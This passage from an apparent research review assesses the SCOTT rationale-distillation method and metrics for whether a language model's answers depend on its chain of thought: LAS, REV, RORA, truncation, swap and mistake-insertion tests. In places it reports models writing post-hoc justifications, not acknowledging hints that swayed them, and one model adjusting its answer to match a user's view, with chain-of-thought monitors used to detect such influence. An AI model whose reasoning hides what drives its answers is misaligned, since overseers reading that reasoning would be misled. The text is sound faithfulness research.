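Better training rationales had a smaller effect. Among students without counterfactual training, contrastive decoding raised LAS over greedy decoding by 1.1 to 5.4 points, and by less than 1.5 in five of the eight comparisons. Differences that small may not mean much, since LAS varied by several points between training runs in Hase and colleagues' original experiments. Combining wrong-answer contrast with counterfactual training did more, raising LAS over the plain greedy student by 7.3 points on CommonsenseQA,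 10.0 on StrategyQA, 5.7 on CREAK and 3.9 on QASC.

Adding counterfactual pairs hardly changed accuracy. The changes ranged from −1.7 to +0.9 points and averaged −0.3, which supports the claim that the method preserves performance. But Wang and colleagues compared only students that write a rationale before answering, with no T5 student that answers directly, so the results do not show how writing the rationale first affects accuracy.

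The student trained on human rationales was the most accurate on all four datasets, leading the next best student by 0.3 points on CommonsenseQA, 2.1 on StrategyQA, 1.2 on CREAK and 3.6 on QASC. Wang and colleagues are suspicious of this lead. They argue that human rationales fit the gold answers less well, so the student learns to answer without them and exploits spurious correlations in the questions.

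The paper's own scores support this explanation on only two datasets. On CommonsenseQA and QASC, human rationales fit the gold answers better than greedy ones. On QASC, where the lead was largest, the student trained on human rationales also had a higher LAS than any other student without counterfactual training. People may have supplied more accurate facts than GPT-NeoX, which got only a third of the QASC questions right.

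### Larger students

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with students of 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. Larger students were more accurate but had lower LAS. At each size, their method gave higher LAS than the baselines and similar accuracy. They conclude that larger models are better at answering without relying on their rationales. This fits the training loss, which does little to make a student use its rationale on questions it can already answer.

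However, LAS could fall as students get larger even if they used their rationales just as much, because a simulator can predict more of an accurate student's answers from the question alone. Suppose a simulator given the rationale predicts 90% of the answers of both a small and a large student. If it predicts 70% of the small student's answers and 80% of the large one's from the question alone, the rationale adds 20 points for the small student but only 10 for the large one. Editing the rationales of students of each size could help distinguish the two explanations, but Wang and colleagues report no such experiment.

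### Two tests that edit the rationale

LAS uses the student's rationales unchanged. In two further tests, Wang and colleagues changed the rationale, placed it in the student's decoder and let the student complete the answer. They kept the question the same and left the student in the factual mode it uses for ordinary questions.

The first test, perturbation, replaced a random half of the tokens in the student's own rationale with random tokens. The second, refinement, replaced the whole rationale with an "oracle" rationale, which the teacher wrote after seeing the gold answer to the test question. Each student received oracle rationales generated with the same decoding method as its training data, except the human-trained student, which received human-written ones.

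The paper gives the changes in accuracy. Adding them to the accuracies above gives these results, in per cent:

| Student | CommonsenseQA: own | Half replaced | Oracle | CREAK: own | Half replaced | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rationales | 75.7 | 74.6 | 98.5 | 81.4 | 78.9 | 93.2 |
| Greedy | 75.2 | 62.9 | 98.9 | 79.9 | 72.2 | 95.1 |
| Empty-answer contrast | 74.9 | 46.9 | 99.3 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 97.1 |
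| Wrong-answer contrast | 75.3 | 54.0 | 99.5 | 80.2 | 70.3 | 98.8 |
| Greedy + counterfactual | 75.0 | 20.6 | 98.8 | 79.7 | 68.5 | 94.6 |
| Empty-answer contrast + counterfactual | 74.9 | 17.0 | 99.4 | 79.3 | 62.6 | 97.2 |
| Wrong-answer contrast + counterfactual | 75.4 | 14.4 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 61.1 | 98.6 |

### What the random tokens disrupt

Replacing half of the tokens lowered the human-trained student's score by 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA and 2.5 on CREAK. The other students without counterfactual training lost 12.3 to 28.0 points on CommonsenseQA and 6.4 to 9.9 on CREAK. Students with counterfactual training lost 54.4 to 61.0 points on CommonsenseQA and 11.2 to 17.4 on CREAK. Wang and colleagues conclude that the human-trained student's answers depend little on its rationales and that counterfactual training makes a student more faithful to its rationales.

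On CommonsenseQA, two of the counterfactually trained students scored below the 20% expected from guessing among five choices, which suggests that something else also happened. Half of each rationale was intact and the question was still available, so a student that made even slight use of either should have beaten chance.

One possible reason is that the garbled text led students to write answers that were not among the choices. The released code counts an answer as correct only if it matches the gold answer's wording exactly, so a stray token would make an answer wrong. The students may instead have fallen back on a habit from the counterfactual pairs, in which the answer suggested by the question is always wrong. But that habit should have pushed accuracy on CREAK below 50%, and accuracy stayed above 61%. Invalid answers therefore seem the more likely explanation, especially since "true"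 and "false" are easier to produce intact than the varied phrases of CommonsenseQA.

Text in which every second token is random is unlike anything these students write or saw in training. A large drop in performance shows that the student needs an intact rationale to answer well, but there could be several reasons for this. The student may follow the argument, copy the answer from it, or only need familiar text to continue from and produce nonsense without it.

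A small drop is ambiguous too. The human-trained student lost only 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA when its rationales were garbled, but gained 22.8 points when it received oracle rationales. At least 22.8% of its answers must have changed when only the rationale did, so it doesn't ignore its rationales in general. It seems to follow a clear rationale and rely on the question when the rationale is unreadable, which might be sensible behavior for a deployed model.

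### What the oracle rationales contain

Oracle rationales raised accuracy on CommonsenseQA by 22.8 points for the human-trained student and by 24.6 points for the student with wrong-answer contrast and counterfactual training. On CREAK, their gains were 11.8 and 20.1 points. Wang and colleagues see this as a practical advantage of their method, because people could correct a student's answers by correcting its rationales.

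On CommonsenseQA, though, every student reached at least 98.5%, so the size of the gain depends mostly on the student's starting score. The largest gain, 24.6 points, took a student from 75.4% to 100%.

The CREAK results are less limited in this way, and they show no sign that counterfactual training helped. With oracle rationales, adding counterfactual training changed accuracy from 95.1% to 94.6% for greedy decoding, from 97.1% to 97.2% for empty-answer contrast, and from 98.8% to 98.6% for wrong-answer contrast. The wrong-answer contrast student gained more from oracle rationales after counterfactual training (20.1 points instead of 18.6), but only because its accuracy with its own rationales was 1.7 points lower. For greedy decoding, the gain was slightly smaller with counterfactual training.

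The source of the rationales made a difference on CREAK. Accuracy with oracle rationales was 93.2% for human rationales, 95.1% for greedy ones and 98.8% for those produced with wrong-answer contrast. Both the student and the oracle text differ across these results, so the gaps could mean that some students follow rationales better or that some rationales are easier to follow.

We would also expect near-perfect accuracy if the students were copying answers from the rationales. GPT-NeoX could not answer most CommonsenseQA questions unaided. Its oracle rationales let students get about 99% right because they carry information from the gold answer, often by stating it. A rationale that read only "It is a waterfall" might work just as well. To test whether people can repair a student's reasoning, an editor would have to correct a false premise without giving the conclusion, for example by changing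 "Sam Harris is a Hindu" to "Sam Harris is an atheist".

### What editing adds to simulatability

Despite these problems, the editing tests provide evidence that a student's rationale affects its answer, which LAS cannot do. The tests change only the rationale and keep the student and the question fixed, so the change in accuracy must come from the rationale. A high LAS does not show this effect, because even students that answer before they explain can score well on it.

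On CommonsenseQA, counterfactual training raised LAS by only 1.9 to 4.6 points, but it raised the loss from garbled rationales by 30 to 42 points. Even allowing for disruption from the garbling itself, the students with counterfactual training were clearly processing their rationales differently when they answered in factual mode.

The best-supported conclusion is therefore that these students' answers depended on the text of their rationales, and that counterfactual training made the students much less able to answer without an intact rationale. It is unclear whether the answers depended on the reasons in that text, because the text usually also stated an answer that the students could copy.

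### Later comparisons

These results are from 2023, when the students were T5 models and their rationales were two or three sentences about everyday facts. *SCOTT* did badly in later studies that used it as a baseline with larger students and harder tasks.

Dai, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Student's Reasoning Generalizability through Cascading Decomposed CoTs Distillation*, trained LLaMA2-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, on rationales from ChatGPT. The training questions came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult tasks such as multi-step arithmetic and tracking shuffled objects. They then tested the students on held-out questions from the same collection and on four other benchmarks. Their own method, CasCoD, trains the student to write a rationale and, in a separate step, to answer from the question and rationale. The accuracies were:

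| Training | BIG-Bench Hard | Other BIG-Bench tasks | AGIEval | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.5 | 33.2 | 31.2 | 71.6 | 53.7 | 48.2 |
| Standard rationale distillation | 54.2 | 28.7 | 21.6 | 59.6 | 45.1 | 41.8 |
| SCOTT | 42.4 | 18.8 | 13.0 | 45.7 | 34.1 | 30.8 |
| CasCoD | 59.4 | 37.0 | 28.3 | 70.6 | 52.7 | 49.6 |

*SCOTT* was 11 points less accurate than standard distillation on average, and 17.4 points less accurate than training on answers alone. Its simulatability gain, averaged over ChatGPT and GPT-4 as simulators, was also lower, at 32.8 points compared with 35.3 for standard distillation and 36.2 for CasCoD. Nearly all of the difference from standard distillation came from the ChatGPT simulator, where the gains were 36.2 points for *SCOTT* and 40.8 for standard distillation. With GPT-4, they were 29.4 and 29.8.

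*Mitigating Spurious Correlations Between Question and Answer via Chain-of-Thought Correctness Perception Distillation* reports a similar comparison from 2025. With LLaMA2-7B, *SCOTT* averaged 31.6% and standard distillation 44.3%. These figures may not be independent, because the researchers took some of their results from Dai and colleagues. With Mistral-7B, the averages were 37.0% and 53.6%. The researchers also used ChatGPT and GPT-4 to judge whether students' rationales support their answers, but they left *SCOTT* out of that comparison.

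Some of these scores look more like the result of failed training than of following rationales. The AGIEval questions have four or five choices, so a student that guessed would score between 20% and 25%, but the *SCOTT* students based on LLaMA2 scored about 13%. They must often have given no valid answer. On BIG-Bench Hard, Mistral was 14 points more accurate than LLaMA2 after standard distillation, but 11 points less accurate than LLaMA2 after *SCOTT* (31.9% against 43.1%).

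The comparisons also appear to have tested only part of the method, and neither study repeated the editing tests. Dai and colleagues describe *SCOTT* as adding counterfactual data and took their rationales from ChatGPT as text, so they probably did not use contrastive decoding. Many of the tasks require derivations, and a rationale for a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem must contain a false step or end in a conclusion that doesn't follow. Training a student to accept such errors may do more damage than training it on a one-sided argument about a commonsense question. The results are good evidence that the published recipe does not transfer easily to new models and tasks, but weak evidence against the 2023 findings on commonsense questions.

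Hendriks and colleagues, who did use CommonsenseQA in their independent T5 implementation, also found *SCOTT* less accurate, but they compared it with students that answered directly. The most favourable later evidence comes from FRODO, which uses the counterfactual loss in a separate reader. Paul and colleagues report that FRODO was 2 to 3 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning and distillation on StrategyQA, QuaRel, OpenBookQA and QASC, and 4.5 points more sensitive to counterfactual rationales. But FRODO combines that loss with other components, and the paper's baselines did not include *SCOTT*.

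Hase and Potts have since trained much larger models, with up to 235 billion parameters, for simulatability itself, using altered questions. Even in these models, the measured improvement depended heavily on which changes the test made. When the change was a cue that might sway the model, such as a hint at an answer, training raised the accuracy of a monitor reading the chains of thought by 35 points. With more general changes, simulatability rose by only 2 points, and the benefit did not extend to cues that steered the model away from an answer.

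## Tests that separate dependence from agreement

Imagine two students that each write a rationale and then an answer. The justifier settles on an answer from the question, then writes a rationale to support it. The follower takes its answer entirely from its rationale, but it works on questions whose answers are easy to guess. A simulator might predict their answers as follows, with invented figures:

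| Student | Predicted from question alone | Predicted with rationale too | Simulatability gain | Answers that change when the rationale argues for something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justifier | 55% | 95% | 40 points | 0% |
| Follower | 97% | 98% | 1 point | 100% |

The justifier has the higher gain because it encodes facts that the simulator lacks, and its rationales reveal which answer those facts led to. The follower has almost no gain because the simulator can predict nearly all of its answers without the rationales. A high gain is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for dependence. The leakage adjustment in LAS cannot fix this because it only regroups predictions about the same unedited text.

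Two students could write identical text for every test question, as the earlier pair did when asked about a candle on the Moon, and any score computed from that text would be the same for both. Sampling several rationales per question would help only if a student's rationales sometimes supported different answers, and the justifier's never do.

### Scoring what a rationale adds

Several metrics handle label leakage better than LAS does. *REV* compares each rationale with a vacuous one, which turns the question and answer into a statement. For the question of where to keep mushrooms fresh, the vacuous rationale is that mushrooms can be kept fresh in the refrigerator. One model, *g*′, predicts the answer from the vacuous rationale *b*, and another, *g*, predicts it from *b* and the real rationale *r*. The score is

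$$\text{REV} = \log g(a \mid r, b) - \log g'(a \mid b)$$

If *g*′ gives the answer a probability of 0.6 and *g* gives it 0.9, the score is about 0.41. The score is zero if the rationale adds nothing and negative if it points to another answer. The average score over a test set estimates conditional V-information, the information about the answer that models of a given type can extract from *r* beyond what they get from *b*.

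On ECQA, a set of human explanations for CommonsenseQA, vacuous rationales scored low on REV but high on LAS and the plain gain. REV also ranked four sources of rationales in the same order as human judges.

REV does not measure whether a student's answer depends on its rationale. On all four datasets in the study, a student that answered first and explained afterwards scored higher on REV than one that explained first (0.584 against 0.560 on ECQA), even though its rationales could not have affected its answers. The human judges agreed with this ranking, so the answer-first rationales may well have been better explanations.

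REV has a further weakness, which Jiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *RORA*, point out. The vacuous rationale can itself give the answer away, and then a good rationale has nothing left to add. Their own metric tries to ignore the words that leak the answer. A small model first learns to predict the answer from the rationale alone, and the researchers find the words it relies on most. A second model then rewrites those words to fit each possible answer. Finally, an evaluator trains on all the versions, with a penalty for relying on anything that differs between them. If *P*<sub>E</sub> is the evaluator's probability and *P*<sub>B</sub> is that of a baseline model that sees only the question, the score is the average over the test set of

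$$\log P_E(a^* \mid q, r) - \log P_B(a^* \mid q)$$

Jiang and colleagues tested the metrics on StrategyQA by adding a plain statement of the answer, such as "The answer is True", to human rationales, and by using that statement alone. The metrics have different scales, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful:

| Metric | Human rationale | Human rationale plus answer | Vacuous rationale | Answer alone |
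|---|---|---|---|---|
| RORA | 0.115 | 0.119 | 0.043 | 0.038 |
| REV | −0.038 | 0.145 | −0.005 | 0.147 |
| LAS | 0.024 | undefined | 0.131 | undefined |
| Plain gain | 0.138 | 0.406 | 0.376 | 0.406 |

Only RORA scores both versions of the human rationale well above the two empty rationales. LAS is undefined in two columns because every rationale in them leaks the answer. On ECQA, LAS is defined throughout, but it scores the bare answer (0.506) above the human rationale (0.365).

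The plain gain in the table uses the formula that the *SCOTT* paper gives for its teachers. The best contrastive rationales in that paper gained 33.0 points on StrategyQA, less than the 40.6 points that a bare answer gained here. The comparison is rough because the simulators were different, but it suggests that a teacher could gain 33 points without giving any reasons.

RORA's scores also correlated better with human judgements of individual rationales than REV's did (0.36 versus 0.05). But both metrics score the text, not its effect on the student, so a justifier that wrote informative rationales would do well on both.

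### Predicting answers to changed questions

An explanation can also support predictions about other questions. If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can, it should also say that penguins can. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, call this counterfactual simulatability. They had language models write related questions for each explanation and kept those to which the explanation implied an answer. For this set *C*, the precision of the explanation is

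$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{q' \in C} \mathbf{1}\big[h(q') = \hat a(q')\big]$$

where *h*(*q*′) is the answer a person would infer from the explanation and *â*(*q*′) is the one the model gives. If an explanation implies answers to five questions and the model gives four of them, its precision is 80%. A second measure, generality, is 1 minus the average similarity between pairs of questions in *C*, so that an explanation scores higher if it applies to more varied questions.

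On StrategyQA, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, where guessing would give 50%. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to find in Casablanca because people in Morocco seldom eat pork, but then said that pork belly is not hard to find there. Explanations that people found more convincing were no more precise.

An explanation can't score well just by stating the original answer, because the changed question has its own answer. But high precision doesn't show that the answer depends on the explanation, since a model that justifies its answer afterward could also score well if it described its own habits accurately. Only an explanation written before the answer can influence it, and Chen and colleagues found that such explanations were not substantially more precise than those written after it.

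Hase and Potts train models for this kind of simulatability. In their main setting, they add a cue, such as the user's opinion of the answer, to a question. The model answers with and without the cue, and a simulator reads the reasoning written with the cue and predicts the answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning to state that the cue influenced its answer, making up to ten attempts. Training then makes the rewritten reasoning more likely and the original less likely.

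Their headline gain of 35 points is in a score called G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{share of influenced answers caught} \times \text{share of uninfluenced answers cleared}}$$

G-mean is more informative than accuracy when influence is rare. The test cues changed about 16% of one model's answers, so a monitor that never reported influence would be 84% accurate but have a G-mean of zero. The gain ranged from 31 to 48 points across four datasets. On SNLI, the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%.

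On two of the four datasets, the 2-point gain for generic changes to the question, such as replacing "most" with "least", came from more consistent answers rather than better reasoning. Hase and Potts also ran a simulator that saw the model's original answer but not its reasoning, and it improved on those two datasets too. Training on cues did not help with generic changes.

After training, one model argued that eating a husband's doughnut was wrong, then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and gave the answer the user had suggested. Such an admission makes the reasoning a better guide to what influenced the answer, which matters for faithfulness, but the answer doesn't have to depend on the reasoning.

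Untrained models vary widely in how often they admit such influence. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models hints that changed their answers. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. These experiments edit the prompt, not the reasoning, so they do not test whether the answer depends on the reasoning.

### Truncation and inserted mistakes

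The simplest edit is to cut the rationale short and ask for an answer. *LIFT* (2025) measures the effect of removing sentence *i* and everything after it as

$$s_i = \log P(\hat a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_n) - \log P(\hat a \mid q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

If the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the whole rationale and 0.3 after only the first sentence, then *s*₂ is about 1.1. A value near zero means the question and the earlier sentences had already settled the answer.

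The method comes from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). They cut a 175-billion-parameter chat model's chains of thought short after each sentence in turn, on eight multiple-choice tasks. In another test, a language model replaced one sentence with a mistaken version, and the chat model continued reasoning from there. One problem said that 30% of people own a television and 24% of those own at least four. After an edit changed 24% to 20%, the chat model calculated 6%, which was not among the choices, and picked 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

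The table gives results for four of the tasks. The middle columns are roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over the places where the researchers cut or edited the chain:

| Task | Changed by truncation | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 points |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
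| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

On LogiQA, many answers depended on the reasoning even though reasoning hardly improved accuracy, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of dependence. On the science questions, which are closer to the *SCOTT* datasets, the model mostly gave the same answer with or without its reasoning.

Lanham and colleagues also found that, on seven of the eight tasks, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than the 175-billion-parameter model did. This supports Wang and colleagues' suggestion, which LAS alone could not establish, that larger students rely less on their rationales. However, the models Lanham and colleagues compared were much larger than those students, and the ones below 13 billion parameters gained little from reasoning.

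Both tests can miss some dependence. A model may work out the missing steps after a cut, or notice an inserted mistake and correct it in the next sentence. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) deals with the second problem by corrupting a step and deleting everything after it, so that later steps cannot correct the error. The type of edit depends on the task. For example, it may be a wrong sum in an arithmetic problem or a swapped name in a logic puzzle.

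Commonsense rationales of two or three sentences have little text to truncate, and often no single step in them would change the conclusion if it were wrong. Replacing the whole rationale makes more sense in these cases.

### Swapping in a rationale for another answer

In a swap test, the researcher writes a fluent rationale for an answer the student did not give, puts it where the student's own rationale would be, and lets the student finish. The swap rate is the share of questions on which the student then gives the answer that the new rationale supports:

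$$\text{swap rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat a(q_i, r_i^{b}) = b_i\big]$$

Here *b*<sub>i</sub> is the new answer to question *i* and *r*<sub>i</sub><sup>b</sup> is the rationale for it. The justifier has a swap rate of 0 and the follower has a swap rate of 1, although the justifier scores higher on simulatability.

This test is stricter than Wang and colleagues' random token replacement because the student has to switch to a particular answer, not just change its original one. The text is also fluent, so a change of answer is unlikely to come from garbled input. Wang and colleagues also tested fluent oracle rationales, but these always supported the gold answer.

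A model can still reach a high swap rate by copying the answer stated in the rationale. Lanham and colleagues note that their model almost always stated its answer in the last steps of its reasoning, and that a reworded chain that still contained the answer would trivially produce the same answer. They therefore reworded only the beginning of each chain. Swapped rationales have the same problem, and removing every sentence or clause that states the new answer fixes it.

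Suppose the student answers no when asked whether someone with back pain would enjoy picking strawberries. The swapped rationale might be "Many farms grow strawberries on raised tables, so someone with back pain can pick them without bending." Removing the conclusion leaves only "Many farms grow strawberries on raised tables." To answer yes after reading this, the student has to connect raised tables with bending, and bending with back pain.

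Suppose two students, a copier and a reasoner, take the test on 200 five-choice questions. The table gives invented counts of how often each one switches to the new answer:

| Text placed before the answer | Copier | Reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rationale for the new answer | 180 (90%) | 170 (85%) |
| The same rationale without its conclusion | 16 (8%) | 120 (60%) |
| Fluent rationale from an unrelated question | 10 (5%) | 10 (5%) |

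With whole rationales, the copier has the higher swap rate. Without the conclusions, its rate is only 3 points higher than with unrelated text, while the reasoner's is 55 points higher. Removing the conclusions lowers the reasoner's rate from 85% to 60%, but this may not be due to copying, since some arguments are hard to follow without knowing what the reasons are meant to support.

The unrelated text gives a baseline for how often answers change only because the student lost its own rationale. This baseline matters most for yes/no questions, where any change counts as a switch to the new answer. A student that guessed at random whenever its own rationale was missing would have a swap rate of 50%.

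The shortened rationales need two checks. First, a model that sees only the rationale should not be able to recover the new answer. If it can, the rationale still leaks the answer. Second, a person who sees both the question and the rationale should usually be able to infer the new answer. If they can't, the rationale no longer supports that answer, and a low swap rate is not evidence that the model being tested ignores its rationales.

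Reporting the swap rate separately for questions the student gets right without a rationale would also help. The reasoning shortcut works on exactly those questions, so a student could have a fairly high overall rate by using rationales only on questions it could not answer without them.

A student may also keep its answer after a swap because the new rationale has a false premise. If the rationale says that the Moon has thick air, a student trained on correct facts about the Moon might reject the premise. That would lower its swap rate even though it had evaluated the rationale. Rationales with true premises, like the one about raised tables, avoid this problem but are harder to write for many wrong answers.

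### Distilled reasoning models

Recent experiments on reasoning models suggest that answers depend on the chain of thought, but often on only a small part of it. Several use distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained on reasoning that R1 wrote. *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) found that small changes to these models' internal activations on the reasoning text could flip their final answers. This is evidence of dependence, but it does not identify which statements matter, because the changes were made to activations rather than to the text itself.

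*A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) compared two edits to the end of a chain. Deleting the final part did less damage than inserting a plausible but wrong final value, especially in the distilled R1 models. The models often copied the wrong value into their answer, so they apparently had little need for the last part of the chain but used whatever result it contained. On a swap test with whole rationales, such a model could look very dependent on the rationale just because it copies the final value. Larger models relied less on the end of the chain and more on earlier steps.

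Some chains continue long after the model has settled on an answer. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, estimated when this happens in nine models on seven benchmarks. At each step, they used the model's internal state to compute its probability of giving the correct answer, and counted the model as committed once this probability passed 0.3. They then checked whether the answer had appeared in the text. The two measures matched on only 61.9% of steps. In 58% of the mismatches they detected, the model kept writing while this probability barely changed.

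To test whether this extra text mattered, Li and colleagues replaced it with text from elsewhere. Accuracy changed by only 0.2 percentage points, while replacing neighbouring or randomly chosen steps lowered it more. Cutting the chain at one of the extra steps gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step. These results pool distilled and ordinary models, so they do not show what distillation changed.

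Li and colleagues compared distilled R1 models with Qwen2.5 models of the same size and architecture, but only by reading their internal states. With distillation, the share of mismatches in which the model kept writing after it had settled on an answer rose slightly at 7 billion parameters, from 53.0% to 57.9%, and fell at 32 billion, from 57.6% to 37.4%. At the larger size, the share of cases in which the internal estimate and the text clearly disagreed rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. Distillation therefore does not consistently make reasoning more or less idle.

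Asking a model to explain why each reasoning step is necessary seems to do little to make its answers depend on those steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested DeepSeek-V3.2, which is not a distilled student, on 100 sentiment classification examples. The paper's measure of how necessary each step was rose only from 14.1% with an ordinary prompt to 15.4% with a prompt that asked for these explanations, although the model wrote about 18 steps instead of 12.

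### True steps and steps that matter

A rationale can affect the answer and still be false. In a medical study from 2026, distillation made a student more accurate while its reasoning became less factual. Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-8B on about 20,000 chains of thought from DeepSeek-V3.2 for questions from a medical licensing exam. They then had another language model, Kimi-K2.6, judge each step of the student's reasoning separately. The results on 1,273 test questions, in per cent, were:

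| | Before distillation | After distillation | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, one answer per question | 72.9 | 76.3 | – |
| Accuracy, vote of 64 answers | 74.7 | 84.1 | – |
| Steps with a factual error | 30.6 | 50.3 | 17.3 |

The judge flagged a step if any claim in it was wrong, so the share of false claims would be lower than the share of flagged steps. Absolute error rates differed with other judges, but errors still increased. Two clinical experts each labelled 450 steps without knowing which model had written them, and both found an increase of about 13 points.

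The student could improve its score without learning much medicine. The vote changed from wrong to right on 159 questions. On 123 of these, the correct option was already the runner-up before distillation, so a small shift in probability was enough to change the result. Writing sound reasoning requires knowing many separate facts, which the student often lacked even when it could imitate the way the teacher explained things.

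Some of the errors came from answer-conditioned chains, which the teacher generated after being shown the answer. These made up only 4.3% of the training chains, but removing them reduced the rise in errors on 500 questions by about a quarter, from 16.0 to 11.8 points. *SCOTT* uses answer-conditioned rationales for its entire training set.

The effect does not occur with every task or student. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions with short explanations, the error rate fell slightly, from 9.2% to 8.6%. Mistral-7B, a weaker student, improved in both accuracy and factuality on the medical questions. Jiang and colleagues think the risk is greatest when a short answer gives little evidence of whether the explanation is right, and when the student is good enough to sound like an expert.

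Whether a step is true is separate from whether the answer depends on it. In a rationale about whether a candle would stay lit on the Moon, the true step "The Moon orbits the Earth" should not affect the answer, but the false step "The Moon has thick air" could change it. A judge can check whether a step is true by reading it, but testing whether the answer depends on it requires editing the step and seeing if the answer changes.

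Jiang and colleagues ran a truncation test on the same students. They stopped each chain at successive steps and measured the probability of the answer the student would eventually give. Before any reasoning, this probability averaged 0.75 for the original model and 0.64 for the distilled one. The distilled student also settled on its answer later, after an average of 1.69 steps instead of 1.35. These results suggest that its answers depended somewhat more on its reasoning, even though the factual audit found that reasoning to be true less often.

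The test does not show whether the false steps influenced the answers. Even on questions that the student got right both before and after distillation, the share of steps with errors rose from 22.1% to 37.5%. Some of these errors may not have affected the answers. In one example, both versions of the student chose the correct option, but while discussing an option it rejected, the distilled version confused the kidney's ability to dilute urine with its ability to concentrate it. Deleting or correcting that step and letting the student finish would show whether its answer depended on the mistake.
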